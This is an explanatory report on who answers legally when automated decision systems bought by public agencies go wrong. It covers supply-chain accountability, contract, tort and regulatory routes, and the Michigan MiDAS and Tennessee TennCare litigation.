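# Who answers for AI errors in government: public agencies and their technology vendors

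## How a bought system comes to make a public decision

Public bodies in many countries use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate for fraud and whom the police should stop. An automated decision system is software that makes or supports such decisions about people. Some systems apply fixed rules that programmers wrote. Others use machine learning, in which a model picks up statistical patterns from past records. Agencies are the public bodies that use these systems and issue the decisions in their own name. They often buy the systems from vendors, the companies that build, configure, supply or run them under contract. When a bought system goes wrong, several bodies of law that developed separately determine who must put it right and who pays.

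The law still lags behind the state's use of algorithmic tools. *Public law litigation in the automated state*, by the British charity Public Law Project, counted 55 such tools on the charity's register of administrative decision-making as of 2025 and warned of a lack of scrutiny by judges. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, said in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) that no specific legal framework governs the state's use of these systems and that public law developed to hold human officials to account.

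### One stopped payment

Dana Hall, an invented claimant, rented a flat in an English town and received £120 a week in housing benefit. One Monday the money did not arrive. Overnight, software had compared her file with payroll records and given it a fraud-risk score of 87 out of 100. The threshold was 80, so the file went into a queue, where a caseworker saw a red flag and suspended the claim.

The caseworker controls the last step. He knows how to read a claim and could have telephoned Dana, but his screen showed a flag without reasons, and he had sixty more files waiting. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that poor design can lead to automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's output too much. An override button may be useless to a caseworker who is short of time.

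The agency behind him knows the benefit rules and the people who depend on the benefits. It chose to buy the software, set the threshold at 80 and decided that a flag could stop a payment before anyone had spoken to the claimant. What it knows about how the model works comes mostly from the sales documents.

The main contractor signed the agency's contract and runs the service, but it wrote little of the software. It hired an integrator to connect the payroll feed to the benefit files and adapt a general fraud model to local data. The integrator's engineers know how the system matches records and handles blank fields. The model's developer has the training data, the test results and a list of known weaknesses, but may not know that a benefits agency uses its product.

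*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same spread of knowledge across AI supply chains in general, and explains why firms fail to pass warnings down them. Firms keep some information confidential for commercial reasons. Some firms do not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks appear only when components are combined. For example, the integrator's matching and the developer's model could each pass their own tests and still fail together on Dana's file.

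### The supply-chain account

The standard account of this problem is *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023). It builds on the older "many hands" problem, which arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to pin responsibility on any one of them. Earlier work mostly looked at contributors within a single organisation. Cobbe and colleagues argue that they now belong to separate organisations, each of which keeps control of its own component and supplies it to the others as a service, with data flowing between them.

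They identify four features of such chains. Interdependent actors split production, deployment and use between them. The actors and data flows keep changing, so a chain may differ from one run to the next. Large providers operate across many markets and at several stages of production. Finally, the chains are consolidating around a few companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A customer therefore depends on its provider far more than the provider depends on any one customer. A fault in an upstream service, such as face recognition that works badly for some groups, passes into every application built on that service.

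Their most useful idea is the "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which an actor doesn't know who is involved. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further along. Dana's agency can identify the main contractor and possibly the integrator, but the developer is at or beyond its horizon.

A review on the legal site Jotwell concludes that it may be impossible to tell which entity, or which combination of entities, caused a given output. Cobbe and colleagues themselves are more cautious. They accept that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account, and want responsibility to follow what each actor does. Their argument is conceptual and based mainly on cloud services. A fixed-rule program that one vendor installs on an agency's own servers has a much shorter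 supply chain.

These supply chains are hard to measure. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents about 36 model providers and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. But public documents leave out private deals, so such a map would miss links like the subcontract between Dana's contractor and its integrator.

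### Four kinds of error

Dana now knows who was in the chain, but not what went wrong. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) distinguishes systems that translate existing policy into code, "top down", from systems that develop policy "bottom up" by learning from data. The two types fail in different ways, and two other kinds of error can occur in either.

Some errors come from a wrong rule in the software. Suppose the law excludes a disability payment from income, but the program counts it. The software then runs exactly as written and miscalculates income in the same way for every claimant who receives that payment. Comparing the statute with the specification and the code reveals the error and shows whether the agency asked for the wrong rule or the vendor coded it incorrectly.

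The rule is right, but the data is wrong because the payroll feed has attached the wages of another person named Dana Hall to the file. The integrator's matching records would show the error, and a phone call might too.

*A wrong model output* can occur even when the rule and the data are both correct. Here, the model gives Dana a high score because she has moved three times in two years, as had many people in past fraud files. Her flag alone is little evidence of a fault in the model, which may be performing as the vendor promised even if only 30 of every 100 flagged claimants have an undeclared change. A fault shows up across many cases, for instance when only 10 flags in 100 are correct, or when the model performs much worse for one group of claimants.

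An agency can misuse a correct output. A flag that is right 30 times in 100 is a good enough reason to call Dana, but not to stop her rent money. If her money is stopped because of the flag, the model has worked as intended, and the mistake lies in the agency's procedure or the caseworker's reading of the screen.

### Public law: the person against the agency

Dana's most direct route is to challenge the agency's decision. She can ask the agency for an internal review, appeal to a tribunal or, as a last resort, seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The Law Commission notes that internal reviews settle many more social security claims than courts and tribunals do. On appeal, Dana must show that the decision was wrong under the benefit rules. In judicial review, she must show something like a misreading of the agency's powers, reliance on an irrelevant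 factor or the lack of a fair chance to answer. An American claimant would invoke due process, the right to notice and a fair chance to respond before the state takes something away. She doesn't have to work out which company erred in any of these challenges. If she wins, the agency restores the payment with arrears or decides again. Compensation for consequences such as debt or eviction is much harder to get.

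The agency cannot defend itself by blaming the vendor, because the legislature gave the agency the power to decide and the duty to pay. The agency can contract out the matching, the scoring and the printing of letters, but a contract between two parties cannot change a statute or waive a third person's rights. The duty usually stays with the agency, but not always, because the legislature can transfer the function itself. Private law has a parallel in the non-delegable duty. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a non-binding Legal Statement on AI harms in July 2026. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the statement's example, in which a National Health Service trust cannot escape liability to a patient for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. The trust can then claim a contribution from the developer.

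So the agency keeps the duty, while the vendor holds much of the evidence. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, observes that many public bodies need information from further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a way to send problems back to the supplier best placed to fix them. One such duty, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of a Law Commission paper on AI, is that public decision-makers must show they took only relevant factors into account. An agency that cannot find out what produced the 87 cannot show that Dana's place of birth played no part. The Law Commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to such decisions. One likely reason is that a court hears a single claimant's case, whereas a model's faults show up across thousands of cases.

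Vendors are mostly outside this route, although claimants in Michigan sued them as state actors, meaning private parties that the law treats as part of the state.

### Contract: the agency against the vendor

Dana has no contract with anybody in the chain. The agency has one with the main contractor, and it can claim if it proves that the contractor broke a term and that the breach caused a loss. It may then win damages, end the contract or make the contractor repair the system. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports the Taskforce's view that contract will generally be the main way to allocate liability within an AI supply chain, and that the parties may divide the risk as they see fit.

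Three contract terms matter most. A warranty is the vendor's promise that the system will meet a stated standard. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from specified claims. A liability cap is the most that a party can be required to pay.

Suppose the vendor warrants that at least 30 flags in 100 will prove correct, indemnifies the agency against claims by the public, and caps its liability at one year's fees, £1 million. Only 10 flags in 100 prove correct, and 4,000 extra people lose an average of £500 each. The £2 million the agency must repay them does not count as a loss under the contract, because the agency owed that money anyway. But the agency also spends £1.5 million re-examining files and £2.5 million settling claims. If the cap covers everything, the vendor pays £1 million and the agency bears £3 million. If the contract exempts the indemnity from the cap,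 the vendor pays £3.5 million, made up of the £2.5 million in claims and £1 million towards re-examining files, and the agency bears £0.5 million.

Vendors' usual terms favor the vendor. The National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) cites an unnamed study in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability and only 17% warranted compliance with regulations. Those figures describe the commercial market, and a large public buyer may get better terms. An indemnity also protects the buyer only if there is money to pay it, and Honigman's *AI insurance gap* describes insurers limiting or excluding cover for AI losses.

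The agency's contract does not bind the integrator or the developer. A flow-down clause extends particular duties along the chain by requiring the main contractor to impose them on its subcontractors, but it works only if the firms upstream accept it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers as a "squeezed middle", exposed to claims from their customers but unable to pass the same risk to the model developer.

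### Tort and product liability: the person against the vendor

Dana could also sue a vendor directly. To win in negligence, she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her foreseeable harm. According to Whittaker's summary, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable, and the developer of a general-purpose model mostly is not, at least for uses it could not foresee, which would leave the integrator more exposed than the model developer.

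English law has a partial answer to the many-hands problem. Normally a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. Where several parties each broke a duty and contributed to a single harm, it may be enough to show that one of them "materially contributed" to the damage. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts could not apply this to AI. The Law Commission sounds less confident, and Freshfields quotes its view that duties in the AI supply chain are "presently unclear". Dana has a more basic difficulty because her loss is financial, and English courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial loss between parties who had no dealings with each other.

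Under product liability, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. In Britain these rules probably do not cover pure software, a gap the Law Commission is reviewing. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, once a claimant presents a plausible case, the company must disclose the relevant evidence, according to the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*. If proof is still excessively difficult, a court may accept that a defect or a causal link is likely (European Parliament summary). A company also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to injured people (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

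The directive would not cover Dana's missing benefit payment on its own, because it compensates only for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data.

Discrimination law may give American claimants another way to sue a vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about private hiring software, a federal judge in 2024 let a claim proceed on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated applicant screening to it. The judge did not decide whether the vendor was liable.

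### Regulation: an authority against either

A regulator can act on a complaint or on its own initiative. It must show that the agency or the vendor broke a regulatory duty, but often need not show that any particular person suffered harm. It can fine the offender or order it to change or stop what it is doing. Dana can complain, but a fine would not help her pay her rent. Brown gives an early private-sector example of a regulator's order. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the developer of the chatbot Replika from processing Italian users' data because of risks to vulnerable people, especially children.

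Each party's duties depend largely on the role the law assigns it. European data protection law puts the main duties on the "controller", who determines why and how to process personal data, and lighter ones on the "processor", who acts on the controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues point out that AI providers tend to call themselves processors in their service agreements, even where they use customers' data for their own purposes. The EU's top court gives the facts more weight than the contract, but someone has to bring a challenge first. The EU's AI Act instead distinguishes between a system's provider and its deployer. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and add duties for others in the supply chain according to their contribution, knowledge and control.

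### Looking before use

People can use most of these routes only after the payment has stopped. An impact assessment is a structured review of the harm a system could do, usually completed before anyone uses it. The agency records what the system will decide and about whom, how it could go wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and what testing and human oversight it therefore needs. Canada uses the answers to calculate a score that determines the level of precaution.

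Cobbe and colleagues doubt that such reviews can work in a long supply chain. An assessor needs to know both how the developer built the model and how the agency will use it, and often no one knows both. The provider may also update the model after the assessment. The objection is strongest where a customer takes a general service on standard terms, but an agency that writes its own tender has more leverage. Abbasi and colleagues list what it can demand: logs of inputs and outputs, a working override, approval of model updates, and acceptance tests with representative users before the system goes live. The supplier decides whatever the agency leaves out. Their scheme is conceptual and has not yet been tested in practice.

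An agency can find some of the worst risks without the vendor's help. Dana's agency had written the procedure under which a flag stopped payment before anyone phoned the claimant, and it could have spotted the risk by rereading that procedure.

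## Michigan: false fraud findings and lawsuits against the state's vendors

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), that could accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and start collecting the money before any employee had looked at the case. MiDAS followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. In his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." People MiDAS had accused sued the state, its officials and the companies that had helped to build the system, whereas claimants in Tennessee's benefits case sued only the agency.

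The state was short of money when it ordered the system. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. State auditors had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years.

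### From a mismatch to a garnished wage

A fraud case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between a person's benefits and wages. Eligibility depended on weekly earnings, but the wage figures covered a whole quarter, so MiDAS spread the income evenly across the weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder gave an example in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. Mary Doe draws benefits in January, finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS divides the $1,300 by the 13 weeks of the quarter and attributes $100 to each, including the January weeks when she had no work. Her truthful report of no income for those weeks then looks false. The code correctly applied a flawed rule, so a programmer looking for bugs would have found none.

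MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, by post or through an online account. Because it searched six years of records, many recipients had long since stopped claiming and had little reason to check an old account. The form did not contain the word "fraud". One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The other was why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. It had eight possible answers, none of which was that she simply thought she qualified. "I needed the money" led to a finding of fraud, as did either of two answers to the effect that someone else had filed or certified the claim. Four answers about misunderstandings or timing led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. Only "other" took the case out of the automatic process.

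Claimants had ten days to reply, or fourteen if they dealt with the agency on paper. MiDAS treated a missed deadline as proof of intentional fraud, although it could not judge intent. Most of its automatic fraud findings came from missed replies, according to a US Department of Labor investigation that Batchelder cites.

MiDAS usually made the finding at night by applying "logic trees", the agency's chains of if-then rules. It then sent notices of the decision and a bill. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the suit against the vendors, was billed $7,095 for benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380, with interest at 1% a month. She had 30 days to appeal. State auditors later found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls to the number on the notices unanswered.

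After 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for payment, and if the person didn't pay, it intercepted their state and federal tax refunds. The agency could then garnish wages, taking part of a person's pay directly from the employer. It collected $5,983.71 in these ways from Kristen Mendyk, who said the forms had gone to an old address.

An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case. But Mendyk's file showed "batch", the label for an automatic change, beside each step of the decision, and the steps took place seconds apart, outside office hours. Staff could also make fraud findings themselves, but they had to use the same logic trees. Returning the last step to a person would have changed little unless that person could also depart from the rules.

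### Counting the errors

A later review reportedly concluded that about 20,900 of the 22,427 fraud findings MiDAS had made automatically involved no fraud. That 93% error rate is the best-known figure about MiDAS, but it applies only to those findings, not to all the claims the system checked.

The source for the number is also weaker than most retellings suggest, though the number itself may still be right. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an earlier appeal, credits the review to Michigan's Auditor General. In the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of March 2021, Lawson noted that the state had never produced such a report and that the plaintiffs had taken their figures from news articles.

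Carr's estimate that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people covers the whole period and presumably includes cases in which staff took some part. According to the state's own evidence, MiDAS was involved in 67,740 fraud decisions. The plaintiffs argued that at least half of those, or about 34,000, were wrong. These two figures count decisions, and one person could receive several (Mendyk received three). Also, "no fraud" does not always mean that the person owed nothing. Mendyk admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. If so, she owed the overpayment but should not have faced the penalty.

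### Who designed it and who tested it

The agency had the final say on policy and controlled the logic trees. It had adopted the rule that no reply meant fraud before it began working with the company that built MiDAS, as Lawson acknowledged in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022).

CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, advised the agency on fraud detection, drafted the tender and ran the project office. Some of its advice made false findings more likely. It recommended spreading income over the quarter when the employer had not responded and the claimant had given no credible figures, and it urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Other advice might have prevented some of the harm. CSG said that the questionnaire should make clear that it concerned fraud and that an examiner should review each decision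 MiDAS proposed. Even with that review, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a proposed decision but not to accept it.

The agency adopted income spreading and ignored the advice about the form. The tender called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", which is hard to reconcile with CSG's own advice about examiners.

FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, won the contract in August 2011. It adapted its commercial product GenTax, coded the agency's logic trees, built the letter templates and trained the staff. Witnesses disagreed about whether its employees also helped word the forms. A third company, SAS Institute, supplied separate fraud-detection software, but by 2023 only CSG and FAST remained as corporate defendants.

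The court record has little on testing before launch. FAST had a test manager, and SAS's contract listed testing as a stage, according to the district court's 2018 *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*. CSG helped check that MiDAS met the agency's requirements. But the 2021 and 2022 rulings mention no test of its accuracy, such as running its rules on cases that staff had already investigated, though such a test may have taken place.

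The system could easily have passed a test against the agency's specification. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, testified that apart from a few hiccups "it did what we thought it was to do". Someone also needed to check whether the specification was lawful, and the evidence does not clearly show that anyone did. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy group, said he had advised against the fraud logic trees and the agency did not listen. He also admitted that he had not reviewed whether some of the forms were legal. CSG's chief executive said that legal compliance was for the state to decide. FAST had promised compliance in its contract.

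### The ruling of March 2021

Cahoo and four other claimants sued the companies and agency employees in 2017. They accused FAST and SAS of negligence and breach of warranty, and CSG of negligence, but in 2018 Lawson allowed only the constitutional claims to proceed. By 2021 the plaintiffs had one claim left, that the defendants had denied them due process. They brought it under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue anyone who uses state authority to violate their constitutional rights.

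CSG and FAST asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial. A judge considering such a request must interpret disputed evidence in favour of the other side. Lawson was therefore deciding whether a jury could find the companies liable, and he never ruled that they were.

Lawson began with factual cause, meaning whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. CSG argued that it had only given advice, and FAST argued that the agency was actually to blame. Lawson found enough evidence against both companies. He wrote that the agency could not have developed MiDAS without CSG's research and management. The older system had given claimants specific facts and relied on human judgment, but the tender CSG drafted asked for automatic decisions when people failed to reply, which was what the plaintiffs complained of. FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS and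 then maintained it. A company could be a cause even though others had contributed, which partly solves the problem of many hands.

FAST had a good reply, though. The agency already treated silence as fraud before FAST arrived, so some plaintiffs might have received the same finding from a clerk. FAST raised this again when it asked Lawson to reconsider, and he answered in January 2022 that FAST had still helped put the policy into effect and keep it running. His answer shows that FAST took part, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

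The companies also argued that the agency's own choices broke the link between their work and the harm. Under Sixth Circuit law, someone else's decision does not break that link if it was foreseeable. Lawson compared CSG to a county probation department that had recommended that a sentencing judge order a treatment programme with religious content. A court had held that the department could be liable even though the judge made the order, because judges naturally follow such advice. The agency had likewise hired CSG for expertise that the agency lacked. CSG instead compared itself to a contractor that had reported doctors to Michigan's licensing department, but that contractor had no influence over the decision to suspend them.

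Lawson found FAST's argument on this point stronger because the company may have had very little control over the agency's policies. But the contract counted against FAST, which had agreed that the letter templates would meet "Federal and State law delivery requirements". There was also evidence of a wider promise that the system would comply with Michigan's unemployment law and federal rules. Claimants usually cannot enforce a vendor's promise to an agency, but the plaintiffs could use this one as evidence that FAST shared responsibility for making the system lawful and could have foreseen the result.

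FAST's last defence was good faith. Officials sued under section 1983 can claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. Private companies cannot claim it, but they may argue that they relied in good faith on the law as it then stood. One court accepted this argument from a union that had collected fees under statutes and precedents valid at the time. FAST said it had followed the agency's instructions and that no law then prohibited automatic decisions.

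Lawson rejected the defence because the relevant law had not changed. A Michigan statute already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and establish the facts, and he did not think a computer program could be one. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, the US Supreme Court had required states to give people a chance to be heard before cutting off their welfare benefits. That left FAST's argument that the state had told it what to do, which he treated as a "just following orders" defence. On this reasoning, an agency's instructions give a vendor little protection when the law already forbids what the agency wants.

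Lawson also refused to decide liability in the plaintiffs' favour. He thought the questionnaires plainly inadequate, but it was unclear whether each plaintiff had seen them and what difference the defects had made. He dismissed the claim of Hyon Pak, who had received the older, clearer questionnaires and whose case had been decided by people.

### When a vendor counts as the state

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a company can violate someone's right to due process only if the law treats it as a state actor. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, set out three ways a company can qualify. It may perform a function that has traditionally and exclusively belonged to the state, act under the state's direction or compulsion, or act jointly with the government. Depending on public contracts for income is not enough. In 1982, the Supreme Court held that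 a private school that got nearly all its income from the state was not a state actor when it dismissed employees.

Lawson's March 2021 ruling had overlooked the companies' argument that they were not state actors, and he addressed it in January 2022. He examined the ties between the state and the conduct the plaintiffs challenged. Employees of both companies worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to the agency's project director. He concluded that the companies had been so closely involved with the agency in creating MiDAS that they were "entwined" with the state. The plaintiffs did not have to prove a conspiracy. He set aside the traditional-function test as a separate ground because the Sixth Circuit limits it to activities such as holding elections and taking land for public use.

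Crawford and Schultz would make this a more general rule for AI vendors. They argue that agencies escape blame by saying they do not understand what they bought, while courts rarely hold the vendors to constitutional standards. In their view, an AI vendor supplies "the core logic, justification, or action" behind the harm, unlike a company that sells the government a word processor. They think the vendor should therefore answer for the harm as other private parties do when they act for the state. Their definition of AI includes some systems without machine learning, so MiDAS is a reasonable test of their argument.

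The Michigan litigation shows that Crawford and Schultz's proposal can work in court, but it only partly supports their reasons. Lawson relied heavily on how the companies worked with the agency. If a company in another state licensed a fraud score to Michigan and its employees never met a caseworker, it would supply more of the decision logic than FAST did but have far fewer of the ties that persuaded Lawson. Crawford and Schultz's argument would cover that company, but Lawson's might not.

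It is also hard to say who supplied the "core logic" of MiDAS. The agency controlled the logic trees and FAST coded them. CSG proposed income spreading but did not run the software or choose its algorithms, so "core logic" arguably describes CSG's contribution as adviser better than FAST's as builder. The rules were the state's own, so the problem was not that Michigan's officials failed to understand a vendor's black box.

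Crawford and Schultz's approach has one advantage over Lawson's. If shared offices and joint teams make a vendor liable, its lawyers have a reason to keep engineers away from the agency, even though working closely with caseworkers is one of the better ways to find a bad rule. Their test, based on what the vendor contributes to the decision, would not create that incentive. But courts have not adopted it, and neither of the Sixth Circuit's rulings in the case settled whether the companies were state actors.

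### Two appeals about the officials

The 2019 appeal came before the parties had gathered evidence, so the judges took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The plaintiffs alleged, among other things, that the state stopped benefits and seized tax refunds without giving them a real chance to respond first. The court held that the right to a hearing before such a loss was clearly established and let the due process claim against the officials continue. The officials had tried to blame the software, but the court replied that "MiDAS did not create itself." The court rejected the equal protection claim because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone singled them out on purpose. It also granted the officials immunity on the Fourth Amendment claim, which concerned unreasonable seizures, because the law on that point was not clear enough.

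By 2023, four plaintiffs remained. Lawson had refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class of claimants, largely because each person would have to show what notice they had received. MiDAS had accused all four after their payments ended, so none had lost current benefits. The state denied them new benefits or took refunds or wages only months or years later, after sending notices and offering appeals. The Sixth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that no earlier case clearly established that this procedure was unconstitutional, so it granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey qualified immunity. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated due process. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

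Batchelder would have let a jury hear the claims against both officials. In her view, the plaintiffs suffered their loss when MiDAS issued the fraud finding, and a later appeal came too late. Even the majority thought it made no sense for a computer program to decide whether someone intended to deceive. All three judges agreed that Suzette Heathcote, whose case involved income spreading, could not join the suit and revive the class action because she had waited four years to try.

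The ruling left the two companies as the only defendants. The people who had run the agency could rely on immunity, but the companies that had advised them and written the code could not.

### What the state paid

In the settlement of another federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state had earlier agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. The legislature then prohibited fraud findings based solely on mismatches identified by a computer. The state also repaid money to many of the people it had wrongly accused. But Carr describes claimants who lost their homes, went bankrupt or could no longer pass a credit check as a result of losing a tax refund or part of their wages.

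In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the plaintiffs sought compensation for such losses in state court because sovereign immunity generally protects states from damages claims in federal court. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages under the state constitution, and the Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. The class had about 3,200 members (Carr gives approximately 3,000), so the average award was about $6,250 before lawyers' fees.

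That class was only about 8% of the 40,000 people in Carr's estimate, partly because claims against the state had a six-month deadline. The Michigan Supreme Court had held in 2019 that the six months began when the state took someone's property, so people who had first lost a refund or wages more than six months before the suit began in 2015 were too late.

The claims against FAST and CSG in *Cahoo* were still pending in June 2023, more than six years after the plaintiffs sued. By then the companies had much less at stake. Lawson had refused to certify a class, so they faced four claimants instead of possibly tens of thousands.

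Lawson did not decide whether the state itself could recover some of the $20 million from FAST for breaking its promise of legal compliance. The agency has since hired the consulting firm Deloitte to design and build a replacement for MiDAS.

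## Tennessee and Indiana: who pays when an outsourced benefits system fails

People accused of fraud through Michigan's MiDAS system sued both the state and its vendors. In Tennessee, by contrast, people who had lost their health coverage sued the state agency but not Deloitte, the consulting firm that had built its eligibility system. They won a ruling that the state had broken the law, but they had not asked for damages. Indiana sued IBM over a failed welfare contract and won more than $100 million, but the people who had waited for benefits or lost them were not parties to the case.

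### How Tennesseans lost their coverage

States run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, and the federal government provides most of the funding. Tennessee's programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. The state began looking for a new eligibility system in 2012, cancelled a contract with Northrop Grumman after long delays, and hired Deloitte in 2016. Deloitte built the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS) partly from components of Georgia's system, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*, published in September 2024. TennCare began using TEDS in March 2019 and launched it statewide on 30 May.

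Like MiDAS, TEDS applies fixed rules. Unlike the systems it replaced, TEDS could decide a case automatically, often overnight. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals a month and another 200,000 checks prompted by new information, so a bad rule could affect many people quickly.

Many of the faults described in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) affected people who had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled. Anyone on SSI gets TennCare automatically, and some people keep TennCare after losing SSI. Those who became disabled before age 22 may lose SSI when they start to draw Social Security on a parent's work record. They then count as "disabled adult children", and TennCare must ignore their Social Security income. For people in the "Pickle"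 category, named after a federal amendment, TennCare ignores only the cost-of-living increases since they lost SSI.

Suppose a man draws $1,400 a month on his late father's record, $200 of it from cost-of-living increases, and the income limit is $950. In the disabled adult child category, he has no countable income. In the Pickle category, only the $200 is excluded, so he has $1,200 in countable income and loses his coverage. Something similar happened to Michael Hill when TennCare moved his records into TEDS in January 2019. The software put him in the Pickle category, calculated that his income was too high and began to end his coverage. The same conversion put Kerry Vaughn in the wrong category, and she received a notice that her coverage would stop on 30 May.

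The information needed to put such people in the right category often existed, but TEDS did not load it reliably. Until 2020, caseworkers had to search for it in another part of the system, and they did not always do so.

The conversion also mixed up families. DiJuana Davis, a mother of five in Nashville, had the same case number in the old system as another family, and TennCare merged the two. It then posted her forms to the wrong address. When no reply came, TEDS ended coverage for her and her children in August 2019, and she could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved. KFF Health News' *Medicaid for Millions in America* (June 2024) reports that she had planned one procedure to prevent pregnancy and another to ease her anaemia. She was uninsured for nearly two months, became pregnant before she could rebook, developed pre-eclampsia, which can kill both mother and child,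 and gave birth prematurely.

Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, explained the merger in a court declaration. TennCare and Deloitte had designed the conversion rules together, and a worker had made a typing error in 2017. TennCare had no way to find the other families it had sorted wrongly, so it relied on them to appeal or apply again.

### The ruling of August 2024

Thirty-five children and adults brought the case, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, against TennCare's director in 2020. It stalled during the pandemic, when federal rules stopped most removals from Medicaid. Judge Waverly Crenshaw held a five-day trial in November 2023 and, in August 2024, ruled at least partly for the plaintiffs on ten of fifteen questions.

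Crenshaw found that programming errors and design defects had kept TennCare from consistently considering every category in which a person might qualify. Yet each termination notice said that TennCare had "looked at you for different kinds of coverage". TEDS assembled these notices from if-then rules, and they cited a 95-page collection of regulations as legal authority. Crenshaw held that this citation violated both the Medicaid Act and due process because it did not identify which rule had ended a person's coverage.

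The notices also didn't say that people who had lost coverage for not sending information could still send it within 90 days, or that people with a good reason for missing a deadline could ask for an exception. These omissions violated due process. TennCare also violated due process by refusing to grant an exception or a hearing on the grounds that someone had never received a letter. Grusin and Edwards (2024), lawyers at the National Health Law Program, which represents the plaintiffs, note in *Case Explainer* that TennCare's own written policy did accept those grounds. The practice was circular for someone in Davis's position, because the wrong address caused her to miss the deadline and also kept her from learning about it.

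TennCare also screened requests for hearings and turned away people who had not shown a "valid factual dispute". Crenshaw held that this denied them hearings that the Medicaid Act and the Constitution guarantee.

The disability claim succeeded because TennCare knew that TEDS was misjudging three disability-related categories, yet took months to fix the problem and kept ending people's coverage in the meantime. This violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. However, the plaintiffs failed to prove that TennCare had no system for accommodating disabled people or that its in-person help broke the law, although Crenshaw thought the accommodation system needed revision.

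TennCare's director blamed the mistakes on inaccurate data, workers or "some other systems defect", according to Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court*. Crenshaw replied, in a passage quoted by Grusin and Edwards, that "TennCare cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers". He added that the agency could have put questions on its forms to collect the facts that TEDS had difficulty recognising. But the source of an error would matter in a contract dispute, where TennCare would have to separate workers' typing errors from errors caused by the conversion rules, and its own part in those rules from Deloitte's.

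Patrick Guyton's case casts doubt on Hagan's claim that the plaintiffs' problems were one-time issues that TennCare had fixed or was about to fix. In May 2023, four years after the launch, TennCare wrongly told Guyton that his coverage would soon end. The marker showing that he was a disabled adult child was missing from its usual place on the screen, and the employee had not looked for it elsewhere. The mistake was partly the employee's, but it was similar to the original fault.

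### A win without a remedy

The plaintiffs asked Crenshaw to order TennCare to restore coverage going forward, until it could check eligibility lawfully, and to tell former members about a state procedure for claiming past benefits. They could not expect much more because of sovereign immunity, which had sent Michigan's claimants to state court. The aim of restoring coverage also helps explain why they did not name Deloitte as a defendant, since a vendor cannot put anyone back on Medicaid.

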